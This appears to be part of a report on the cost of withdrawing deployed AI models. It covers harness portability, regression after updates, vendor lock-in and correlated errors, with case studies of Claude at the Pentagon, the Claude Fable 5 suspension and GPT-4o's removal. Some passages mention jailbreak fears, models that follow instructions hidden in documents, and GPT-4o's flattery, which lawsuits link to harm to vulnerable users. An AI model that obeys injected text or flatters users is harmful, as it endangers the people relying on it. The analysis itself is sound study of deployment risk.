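An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, controls what it sees, and handles its errors. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) finds that a model that does well in one harness can do much worse in another. In *VERSE* (2026), harnesses tuned for one model gave almost no benefit on a different one, averaged over ten harnesses. Fixes for common mistakes, such as misplaced quotation marks in commands, still helped, but fixes for one model's peculiarities did not.

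Other results are more encouraging. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models, by 9.8 points on average, although the set of tasks was small. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's coding score by 17.3 points but Gemini 3.7 Flash's by only 0.3. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), harnesses tuned for Claude Opus 4.6 by three different methods improved the weaker Haiku 4.5 by 5.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points. All these figures compare a tuned harness with an untuned one on the new model. If the gain is near zero, the bank has lost its investment in tuning, but its agent still works about as well as it would with an untuned harness.

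Fine-tuning, or further training on the bank's own examples, changes the numbers inside a particular model. The bank can keep its examples, but it has to fine-tune the new model on them and test the result. Some systems have a similar problem with memory. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues study "soft prompts", strings of numbers that represent a user's preferences and become useless when the model changes, and propose a way to convert them with less computation.

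Notes in ordinary text are easier to move, though the new model may act on them differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes moving an agent's stored state between three models and measuring how often the agent followed its rules under pressure. Compliance changed by 3.3 points for one pair of models and 2.5 for another, and did not change significantly for the third. Changes of that size would be tolerable for a rule about tone, but less so for one about proof of income.

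### Why the bank has to test everything again

Software engineers use the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right before an update and wrong afterwards. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60 per cent in some updates of small open models. Recent commercial models are steadier, but their answers still change more than their average scores suggest.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a difference between two models on a question as reliable only if it was statistically significant and the success rates were at least 20 percentage points apart. Between 12 and 24 per cent of questions showed a reliable difference, depending on the test and the pair of models. On hard mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall but did reliably worse on 6 per cent of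 the questions. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so the share would probably be lower for routine loan files.

On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. A loan officer reading the model's output would hardly notice these differences, but a program might reject the output because of them.

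*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds no universal signal for which individual cases a model will handle worse after an update, so the bank can't simply test the files most likely to go wrong. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one request may pass through five separate prompts, such as those that check safety, classify the question and format the reply, and each needs testing again. If each step still works in 98 per cent of cases, failures are independent, and no later step corrects them, the whole chain works in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98⁵).

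*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full model replacement at the software company Verint, whose system answers questions for call-centre staff in about 5.3 million chats a month. Internal checks on privacy, bias, licences, cost and location ruled out many models before anyone compared their answers. Two OpenAI models then failed because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needed. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand so that the team could correct for errors in its automatic grader.

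Verint narrowed its options for replacing Claude 3 Haiku to five models, all of which gave better answers than the old model. But the only one available in every region Verint needed couldn't process files, so Verint chose two models. Approval and availability limited its choice at least as much as quality did. The Pentagon also faced re-certification when it set out to replace Claude in 2026.

People also have to adjust to a new model. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together if the system starts making mistakes where the person has learnt to trust it. Personal attachment can make adjusting harder, as it did for some users of GPT-4o.

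### What standards can and cannot remove

Common standards can remove most of the work of adapting interfaces and tool-calling formats and exporting stored data. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives models a common way to connect to outside tools. Legal duties to make switching easier mostly concern this kind of work. Standard contract clauses could also shorten negotiations.

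Standards can't make two models behave alike, however, and loan officers would still have to learn where the new one goes wrong. Shared test formats would make re-validation easier, but someone would still have to run the tests and judge the failures. The substitute can't start until the slowest step is finished. If re-testing takes 30 days and rewriting the interface takes 3, a perfect interface standard saves at most 3 days, and possibly none if the bank can do both at once.

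### When two suppliers turn out to be one

A bank may buy its loan agent from one software company and keep a rival's product in reserve. If both products run on the same model, withdrawing that model stops both. If, for example, each model has a 5 per cent chance of being withdrawn in a given year, and withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing both products is 0.25 per cent with two different models and 5 per cent with a shared one. Buying the same model through two cloud companies protects the bank against an outage at one of them, but not against the withdrawal of the model.

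The American order that took Fable 5 out of service in June 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, warned that a model's availability no longer depends on commercial contracts alone. The Japanese journalist 石川 (2026) reports in *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない?* that Forrester advised companies to list the AI inside the products they buy and to ask each supplier for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models a product uses. Forrester also advised them to ask how the supplier will announce changes and whether it has tested a plan for losing its model. 石川 adds that a company may not know which models its contractors' agents use.

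Even a supplier's own answer about which model it uses may be unreliable. Kim cites research that identifies models from their replies to trivial questions. It found that some products sold under a proprietary name gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of a freely available model. Tracing data could also reveal some of the models behind a firm's software. A security chief interviewed in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* advises firms to know what data goes where and to whom.

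### Why providers gain from lock-in and customers accept it

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) is the standard survey of the economics of switching costs. In a simple two-year example, it costs any provider $100,000 a year to serve the bank, and changing provider after the first year would cost the bank $60,000. In the second year the provider can charge up to $160,000 before the bank leaves. Providers compete for that profit by cutting their first-year price to as little as $40,000. The bank then pays $200,000 over the two years, which equals the cost of providing the service if we ignore interest.

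The bank may therefore accept lock-in knowingly, because it gets the discount first. It may also underestimate the later cost, or the manager who signs the contract may expect to have left the job by then. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition in practice is usually weaker than in this simple case, and that firms probably choose incompatible products too often. A challenger has the opposite incentive, because it wins customers by making it easy to switch. This helps explain why smaller providers copy a leader's interface.

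The early discount compensates the bank but not others who are harmed because a regulator hesitates to withdraw the model. Neither party's accounts include that risk, so even a deal that is fair to the bank can produce more lock-in than is good for the public.

AI prices have fallen so quickly that higher second-year prices would be hard to spot. Kim's data do fit the theory in another respect, since only 8 per cent of the moves that named a destination went to a different provider. That share was about the same whether or not the retirement had broken anything. However, another 16 per cent added a second provider, and some customers may have stayed because the successor was better.

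### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Much of this difficulty could disappear if models are converging to the point where any leading model can do the same work with the same instructions. For some tasks the evidence already supports this. Casey and colleagues tried several ways of adapting Verint's old prompt to a new model, and none was clearly better than leaving it unchanged. Venkataraman and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less performance when the prompt was not adapted. In Kim's sample, 78 per cent of applications only sent prompts, and their developers typically changed a handful of lines.

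The evidence that one model can easily replace another is convincing for answering questions from supplied documents, extracting facts from records and writing short programs, provided the new model is at least as capable as the old one. These tasks have simple instructions, and errors in them are fairly easy to measure. The evidence is much weaker for agents that use many tools, for fine-tuned models, and for work where an exact format or a rare mistake matters. The three models Xu and Wu compared came from one company and had similar average scores, yet their answers differed reliably on a substantial share of hard questions.

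The loan agent does both kinds of work. Another model could probably take over summarising the applicant's documents within days, but the bank might need months to trust it to recommend who gets a loan.

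## What three real withdrawals cost

The bank with the loan agent is invented, but real users have had to give up models that worked. The Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. In June 2026, software developers lost access to a newer version, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days and carried on much as before. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that OpenAI restored access for paying customers within days.

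### Claude at the Pentagon

In late 2024, Claude became the first advanced AI model to pass the American military's checks for classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes it as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. It summarised large amounts of raw information and had no connection to weapons. Staff often used it through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of the BBC's report, says analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then passed the material to Claude and other models for tasks such as finding possible targets.

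This arrangement ended over contract terms, not a malfunction. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports the military's reply that such surveillance was already illegal and that internal policies already restricted autonomous weapons. Officials objected to a supplier having any say in how the military used a lawful tool.

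Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). He also argued that today's technology can't safely handle some uses (MeriTalk, *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*).

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon's deadline for an agreement with Anthropic, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon and a few others had up to six months. Hours later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to companies from hostile countries.

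News reports give different dates for this designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on X on 27 February, so the BBC dates it to February. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, uses that date for the designation. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon made it public on 5 March. Anthropic (2026) says in a court brief that it didn't receive the determination itself until 19 March.

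The deadline is uncertain by about a week for the same reason. Six months from Hegseth's announcement ended on 27 August, and six months from the formal determination ended on 3 September. The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) calls that date earlier than the Pentagon's deadline, which fits a count from the formal determination in March. The BBC, however, puts the Pentagon's deadline in late August.

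### Whether the Pentagon had a substitute

Claude was the only model approved for the classified networks until the week of the order, when xAI became the second company to win approval, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). CBS News still described Claude as the only one in use there. The Pentagon therefore had a second approved supplier, but no work there relied on it yet. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks the night of the order.

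Officials knew beforehand that this would be a problem. In mid-February one conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, had warned Hegseth about relying on a single provider. He told Fortune (2026) that this was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

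A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But the replacement needed security approval, and staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

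Reuters collected estimates of recertification times three weeks after the order. One contractor thought recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, because developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows.

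On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources contradicted this, saying the department was still using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, including for operations against Iran. Several described it as part of Maven. Perhaps Palantir had moved Maven's standard functions while some analysts kept using Claude alongside them, but neither report establishes that.

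On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and more than a month after the deadline, and the BBC could not find out why it was late. The work took less time than Saunders had predicted, but it may have taken longer than necessary because some staff didn't want to switch. According to Air Force Times, one technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of a federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement.

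### What the Pentagon lost

Nobody has published a total cost. The Reuters report describes staff going back to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude used to do, and developers losing agents they had built to sift through data. Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, but that figure covers everything Palantir does under them, so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing one model.

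Opinions differ on whether the replacements are worse. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The model explains only part of that gap, because the official also complained that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, didn't let users build agents or connect it to their email.

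Contractors that already used several models expected less trouble. Lockheed Martin said it foresaw minimal impact because it didn't depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. This was a forecast made at the start, and a company that sells weapons to the Pentagon had reason to play down the order's effects. Still, it is the closest this case comes to comparing users with and without alternatives.

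Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the order, many of them out of sympathy, so Anthropic's net loss is hard to calculate. The designation was also narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, which barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers said in court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

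Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on 27 August. The August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a fairly contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

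On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems, but the California ruling against the broader restrictions still stood.

The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation. So dependence on Claude was part of the reason for getting rid of it. Users who depend on a model they don't control may hesitate to withdraw it, but they may also leave before the provider can cut them off.

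The cost of withdrawal affected the Pentagon's timetable for dropping Claude more than its decision to drop it. Because the Pentagon could use Claude while it prepared the replacements, many users avoided the gap (s in the formula for the cost of withdrawal) that an immediate shutdown would have caused. A long phase-out was tolerable because the dispute was about terms of use. If investigators had found that attackers could control Claude through the documents it read, the same phase-out would have left classified networks exposed for seven months in a year when the country was at war. We can't tell from this case whether the Pentagon would have switched Claude off immediately in that situation.

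### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government forced an immediate withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards for selected users. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

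The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic disputed the grounds, partly because it believed rival models had the same capability. According to Bove, the company had already resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

About a week before the suspension ended, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned for all customers on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the authorities early access to future models for testing and to work with other companies on a common way of scoring jailbreaks.

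Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from late May that was available in the same tools. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, and Fable 5 scored 80.0 per cent. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension to find out whether that difference mattered in practice.

Hua looked at pull requests on GitHub, which are proposals to add code to a project. When somebody accepts a proposal, the code is "merged". Anthropic's programming tool can add a line naming the model it used, so Hua could tell which model had helped with each request. The study covers 297 developers who used Fable 5 during the three days it was available, and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and, as far as the data showed, never used Fable 5.

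Simply comparing Fable 5's users before and during the suspension could mislead, because other things might have changed in June. Hua therefore compared the change among these users with the change among the other developers over the same days, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The model is

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε.

Y is 1 if a developer's pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if not. α allows for lasting differences between developers, γ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and ε for chance. The three P terms mark pull requests from Fable 5's users before its release (P₀), during the three days it was available (P₁), and in the two weeks after its return (P₃), with the suspension as the baseline. The effect of having access to Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

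Developers switched away from Fable 5 almost completely when it was suspended. In the three days before the suspension, 82.3 per cent of the Fable 5 group's requests in the sample named that model. During the suspension, 0.9 per cent did, and 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points only, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, or with a loss of about 4 points when Fable 5 was suspended.

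During the suspension, these developers merged about 92 per cent of all their requests within a week. If merged requests are a fair measure of value, Opus 4.8 delivered more than 98 per cent of what Fable 5 did on the central estimate, and more than 95 per cent at the upper end of the interval. Both are higher than the 90 per cent assumed for the substitute in the invented $10 million example.

Hua tried many variations, including different weights and time limits for merging, and the estimates ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. The only statistically significant estimate was a 3.6-point benefit from Fable 5, which Hua got by including all the developers' requests, whether or not they named a model, and weighting each developer equally. The developers didn't slow down either. They opened 4.8 requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had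 no reliable comparison group for these counts.

After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9 per cent of developers' requests named it. This isn't clear evidence that they no longer wanted it, because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it for the first week and had just released another model. Many requests didn't involve Fable 5 even when it was available, so Hua also estimated its effect on a request that did use it, at 2.7 points with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

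Results were much the same for voluntary upgrades. Hua followed 1,208 developers who moved to newer Claude models on five other occasions in 2026, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Where Anthropic published scores for both models, the newer one scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua suspects that developers mostly give the models tasks that older ones could already do.

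### What the Fable 5 study leaves out

Developers had little time to come to depend on Fable 5. In three days they had hardly begun to adjust their prompts to it or learn where it went wrong, and no company's security department had spent months approving it. The study measures how much people lost when they returned to a slightly older model, but a hospital that had relied on Fable 5 for a year could have had a much harder time.

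A merge is also weak evidence of quality. Hua checked 2,019 requests and found that the developer who opened the request had also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. A developer in a hurry could have accepted worse code from Opus 4.8 without anyone noticing. Developers later reversed about 0.3 per cent of the merges for either model, but reversals would only reveal errors serious enough for someone to undo the whole change.

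Before Fable 5's release, the group already merged 92.7 per cent of its requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. Hua therefore also looked at merges within an hour, which were less common and left more room for improvement. The estimated effect was zero, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points, too wide to rule out a noticeable loss.

The data also leave out most of the work. Only about 1 per cent of merged requests made with Claude's programming tool name the model in their description. Hua found that requests with and without the name had similar merge rates, which is reassuring, but the data include no private company code.

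A more serious gap for estimating the cost of withdrawal is that Hua left out the first weekend after the suspension, because requests from those days could contain code written with Fable 5. That was sensible for comparing two models, but any disruption from the switch itself would have been greatest in those days. The study therefore gives some evidence about q, the quality of the substitute, but little about the delay s or the cost of adoption m.

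Both were probably small here, because Opus 4.8 came from the same provider. Developers kept the same contract and tools, and could often switch by choosing another name in a menu. If the government had barred Anthropic itself, as the Pentagon did, developers would have needed a different supplier. And if the jailbreak had also worked on Opus 4.8, that model would have been no use as a substitute.

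Hua mentions an earlier natural experiment with a larger withdrawal. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, the overall output of experienced Italian programmers on GitHub didn't change compared with that of programmers in other European countries, but AI wrote a much smaller share of programmers' code then.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Companies that used GPT-4o in their own software could still access it, so the withdrawal mainly affected people who used the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 looked like an almost ideal substitute because it did better on most tests, worked in the same app for the same price, and was ready immediately. In the formula, s and m were zero and q was above 1, so users should have lost nothing.

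Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and curt, and some said they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to give paying subscribers GPT-4o back, and it returned within days. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Users were angry partly because the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question had broken on launch day, which made the new model look worse than it was.

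In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others treated it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice was a major reason private complaints became a collective protest about users' rights. People who post about a protest aren't typical users, so the study explains why some objected but can't be used to estimate how many did.

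A similar thing had happened in 2023 at Replika, a company that sells AI companions, when it removed the option of erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that customers felt their companion had become someone else. They mourned the old one and valued the new one less.

There were safety reasons to withdraw GPT-4o, although OpenAI presented the August change as an upgrade. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model too flattering. Several families later sued, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicidal or deluded relatives, which OpenAI disputes. The warmth and agreeableness that some users loved were close to the qualities critics thought dangerous, so a safer substitute was likely to disappoint the most attached users, however well it performed on tests.

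OpenAI tried again in 2026, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity because people with free accounts couldn't choose it, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't bring the model back.

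In the intervening six months, most users had moved to newer models on their own, and OpenAI had added ways to make those models sound warmer. The interval worked as an unplanned phase-out, but it also gave people who were using GPT-4o in a harmful way more time with it.

### Comparing the three

The cases differ in more than the quality of the substitute.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
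|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the withdrawal | The president and the defence secretary | The government barred foreign users, so Anthropic cut off everyone | OpenAI |
| Reason | Contract terms | Fear of jailbreaks | A newer model |
| Notice | Six months | None | None in 2025, two weeks in 2026 |
| Earlier use | Over a year | Three days | Over a year |
| Substitute at the start | A rival approved that week but not yet in use | An older model from the same provider | A newer model from the same provider |
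| Duration | 220 days until use ended | 19 days, then restored | Days in 2025, permanent in 2026 |
| Known loss to users | Manual work and rebuilt software, with no total | 1.4 points on the merge rate, possibly zero | Distress and disrupted routines, with no total |

The withdrawal was easy where users could switch to an approved model and hadn't built much around the old one. It was difficult where the replacement still needed approval and the old model was part of a large platform. This fits the estimates for the bank's loan agent, in which security approval and re-testing would take much longer than changing the software. Kahn made a similar point about the Pentagon's delay, telling the BBC that these systems "are not just plug and play".

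GPT-4o doesn't fit easily with a rule based only on technical substitutes. Everyone had an approved replacement and there was little software to rebuild, but OpenAI still reversed its decision to withdraw the model. Perhaps users' attachment to a model counts as integration into their habits instead of their computer systems. But if every reason for resisting a withdrawal counts as integration, the claim that shallow integration makes withdrawal easy becomes true by definition.

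Several other explanations fit the contrast between the Pentagon and Fable 5 equally well. Military networks have unusually strict security rules, so any change might take months, even for a customer with three approved suppliers. The Pentagon had used Claude for far longer. It also had six months to comply, and organisations often use all the time they have, whereas Hua's developers had no choice about when to stop. With three cases and at least this many differences between them, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

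The three losses were also measured differently. Hua counted merged code, reporters collected complaints from anonymous Pentagon officials, and the evidence about GPT-4o comes largely from social media. Interviews with 20 angry Fable 5 users might have made that withdrawal look damaging, and a count of completed work at the Pentagon might have shown a smaller loss than its staff described.

All three are also cases in which somebody ordered a withdrawal. If officials or companies have ever left a suspect model in service because replacing it would be too disruptive, the public may never have heard about it. Such cases would be the best evidence that dependence makes people hesitate. The Pentagon example suggests the opposite, since its leaders gave the order knowing they had no good replacement, although they allowed themselves six months to find one.

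A better comparison would follow many customers who lose the same model on the same day, some with a tested second supplier and others without. Providers retire models several times a year, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for another government order. They would need the customers' records of interrupted work, which aren't available from GitHub or newspapers.

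## Whether models from different providers share the same faults

A second supplier helps the bank only if the reason for withdrawing the first model doesn't apply to the second. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms that other companies were willing to accept, so it could use their models instead. But if a regulator withdraws a model because it follows instructions hidden in documents, the bank may have no usable replacement, since its second model may follow them too. A defect that several models have is a shared fault.

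### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to protect critical systems by writing the same program several times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates this method, called N-version programming, to 1978. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that both programs make, because then they agree.

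*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set wouldn't weed out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

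Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, far more than would be expected if they failed independently, and on a few inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded, in a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". They had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

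The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that the most critical software has to fail so rarely that no experiment can confirm that its versions fail independently.

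Spare versions can still help when their failures aren't independent. Later analyses of the same 27 programs found that a majority vote among three failed much less often, on average, than one program alone, though the benefit was smaller than it would have been with independent failures. Whether versions fail independently matters again now that language models have made extra versions easy to write, especially if one model writes them all.

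### How a shared fault raises the threshold

In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a joint failure, which explains why one unit failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected others. Typical coupling factors are shared design, software, or maintenance staff. The failures need not happen at the same moment. In Rausand's example, several gas detectors in a humid room may break down weeks apart. Similarly, an attack on one AI model might work on another only after somebody adapts it, which would leave users a little time to prepare.

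Engineers measure the problem with the beta factor, β, the share of one unit's failures whose cause disables all the units. If each of two units fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The bank's two models each have a 5 per cent chance of withdrawal in a year. The chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent if β is 0 and 5 per cent if β is 1, which are the two figures given earlier. If β is 0.2, it is about 1.2 per cent. Adding more suppliers soon stops helping if some failures are shared. Ten independent units that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together one time in 10²⁰. If 1 per cent of failures are common to all ten, they fail together about one time in 10,000.

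The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist about a system's design and operation for estimating β, the fraction of failures that share a common cause. For duplicated sensors, the estimate is usually between 1 and 10 per cent. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI models, because too few have been withdrawn to calculate one.

When failures are rare, β is close to the probability that the second unit is lost given that the first one is. Call that probability r. In the invented $10 million example, withdrawing the model costs $95 million if the substitute is usable and $300 million if it isn't. If the substitute must be withdrawn too with probability 0.5, the expected cost is

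0.5 × $95 million + 0.5 × $300 million = $197.5 million,

and the withdrawal threshold rises from 9.5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

| Chance that the substitute must go too (r) | Expected cost of withdrawal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $95 million | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | $115.5 million | 11.6% |
| 0.25 | $146.3 million | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | $197.5 million | 19.8% |
| 0.75 | $248.8 million | 24.9% |
| 1 | $300 million | 30% |

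At a 20 per cent probability of harm, the expected harm is $200 million, so a regulator facing r = 0.5 has only just enough reason to shut the model down. Late discovery removes that reason. If users pay $20 million to adopt the substitute and lose it the day it starts, the bad outcome costs $320 million and the average cost of a shutdown rises to $207.5 million. This exceeds the expected harm, so the regulator leaves the model running.

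A shared fault that nobody notices is no better, because the danger remains after the bank switches to the substitute. With r at 0.5, withdrawal therefore removes only about half of the expected harm, and the threshold doubles to 19 per cent.

The regulator can do much better if, before ordering the withdrawal, it gives the substitute the same test that the first model failed. If the substitute passes, withdrawal costs $95 million and prevents an expected $200 million of harm, a gain of $105 million. If the substitute fails, the regulator keeps the first model in service and gains nothing. The average gain is $52.5 million, compared with $2.5 million if the regulator orders the withdrawal without testing the substitute. The test is therefore worth up to $50 million in this example, provided its result doesn't change the estimate of p.

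A worse substitute can also be the better choice if it is less likely to share the fault. One that delivers 70 per cent of the value instead of 90 raises the cost of withdrawal to $145 million. But if its r is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected cost falls from $197.5 million to $160.5 million. An older model or a set of fixed rules might qualify.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

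Some of this similarity may come from errors in the tests. When the official answer to a question is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked as making the same mistake. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contain an error. As models improve, such questions account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

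Accurate models also agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Shashwat Goel and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Take two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the questions. The corrected similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

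so models that actually agree on 91 per cent score 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues use also takes account of how much probability a model gives each answer. They found that similarity tends to rise with capability, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it.

That last result matters for a bank that asks one model to check another's loan recommendations, because a similar model may approve the mistakes the bank wants it to catch. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse" and lists it among six main risks for organisations that run several agents together.

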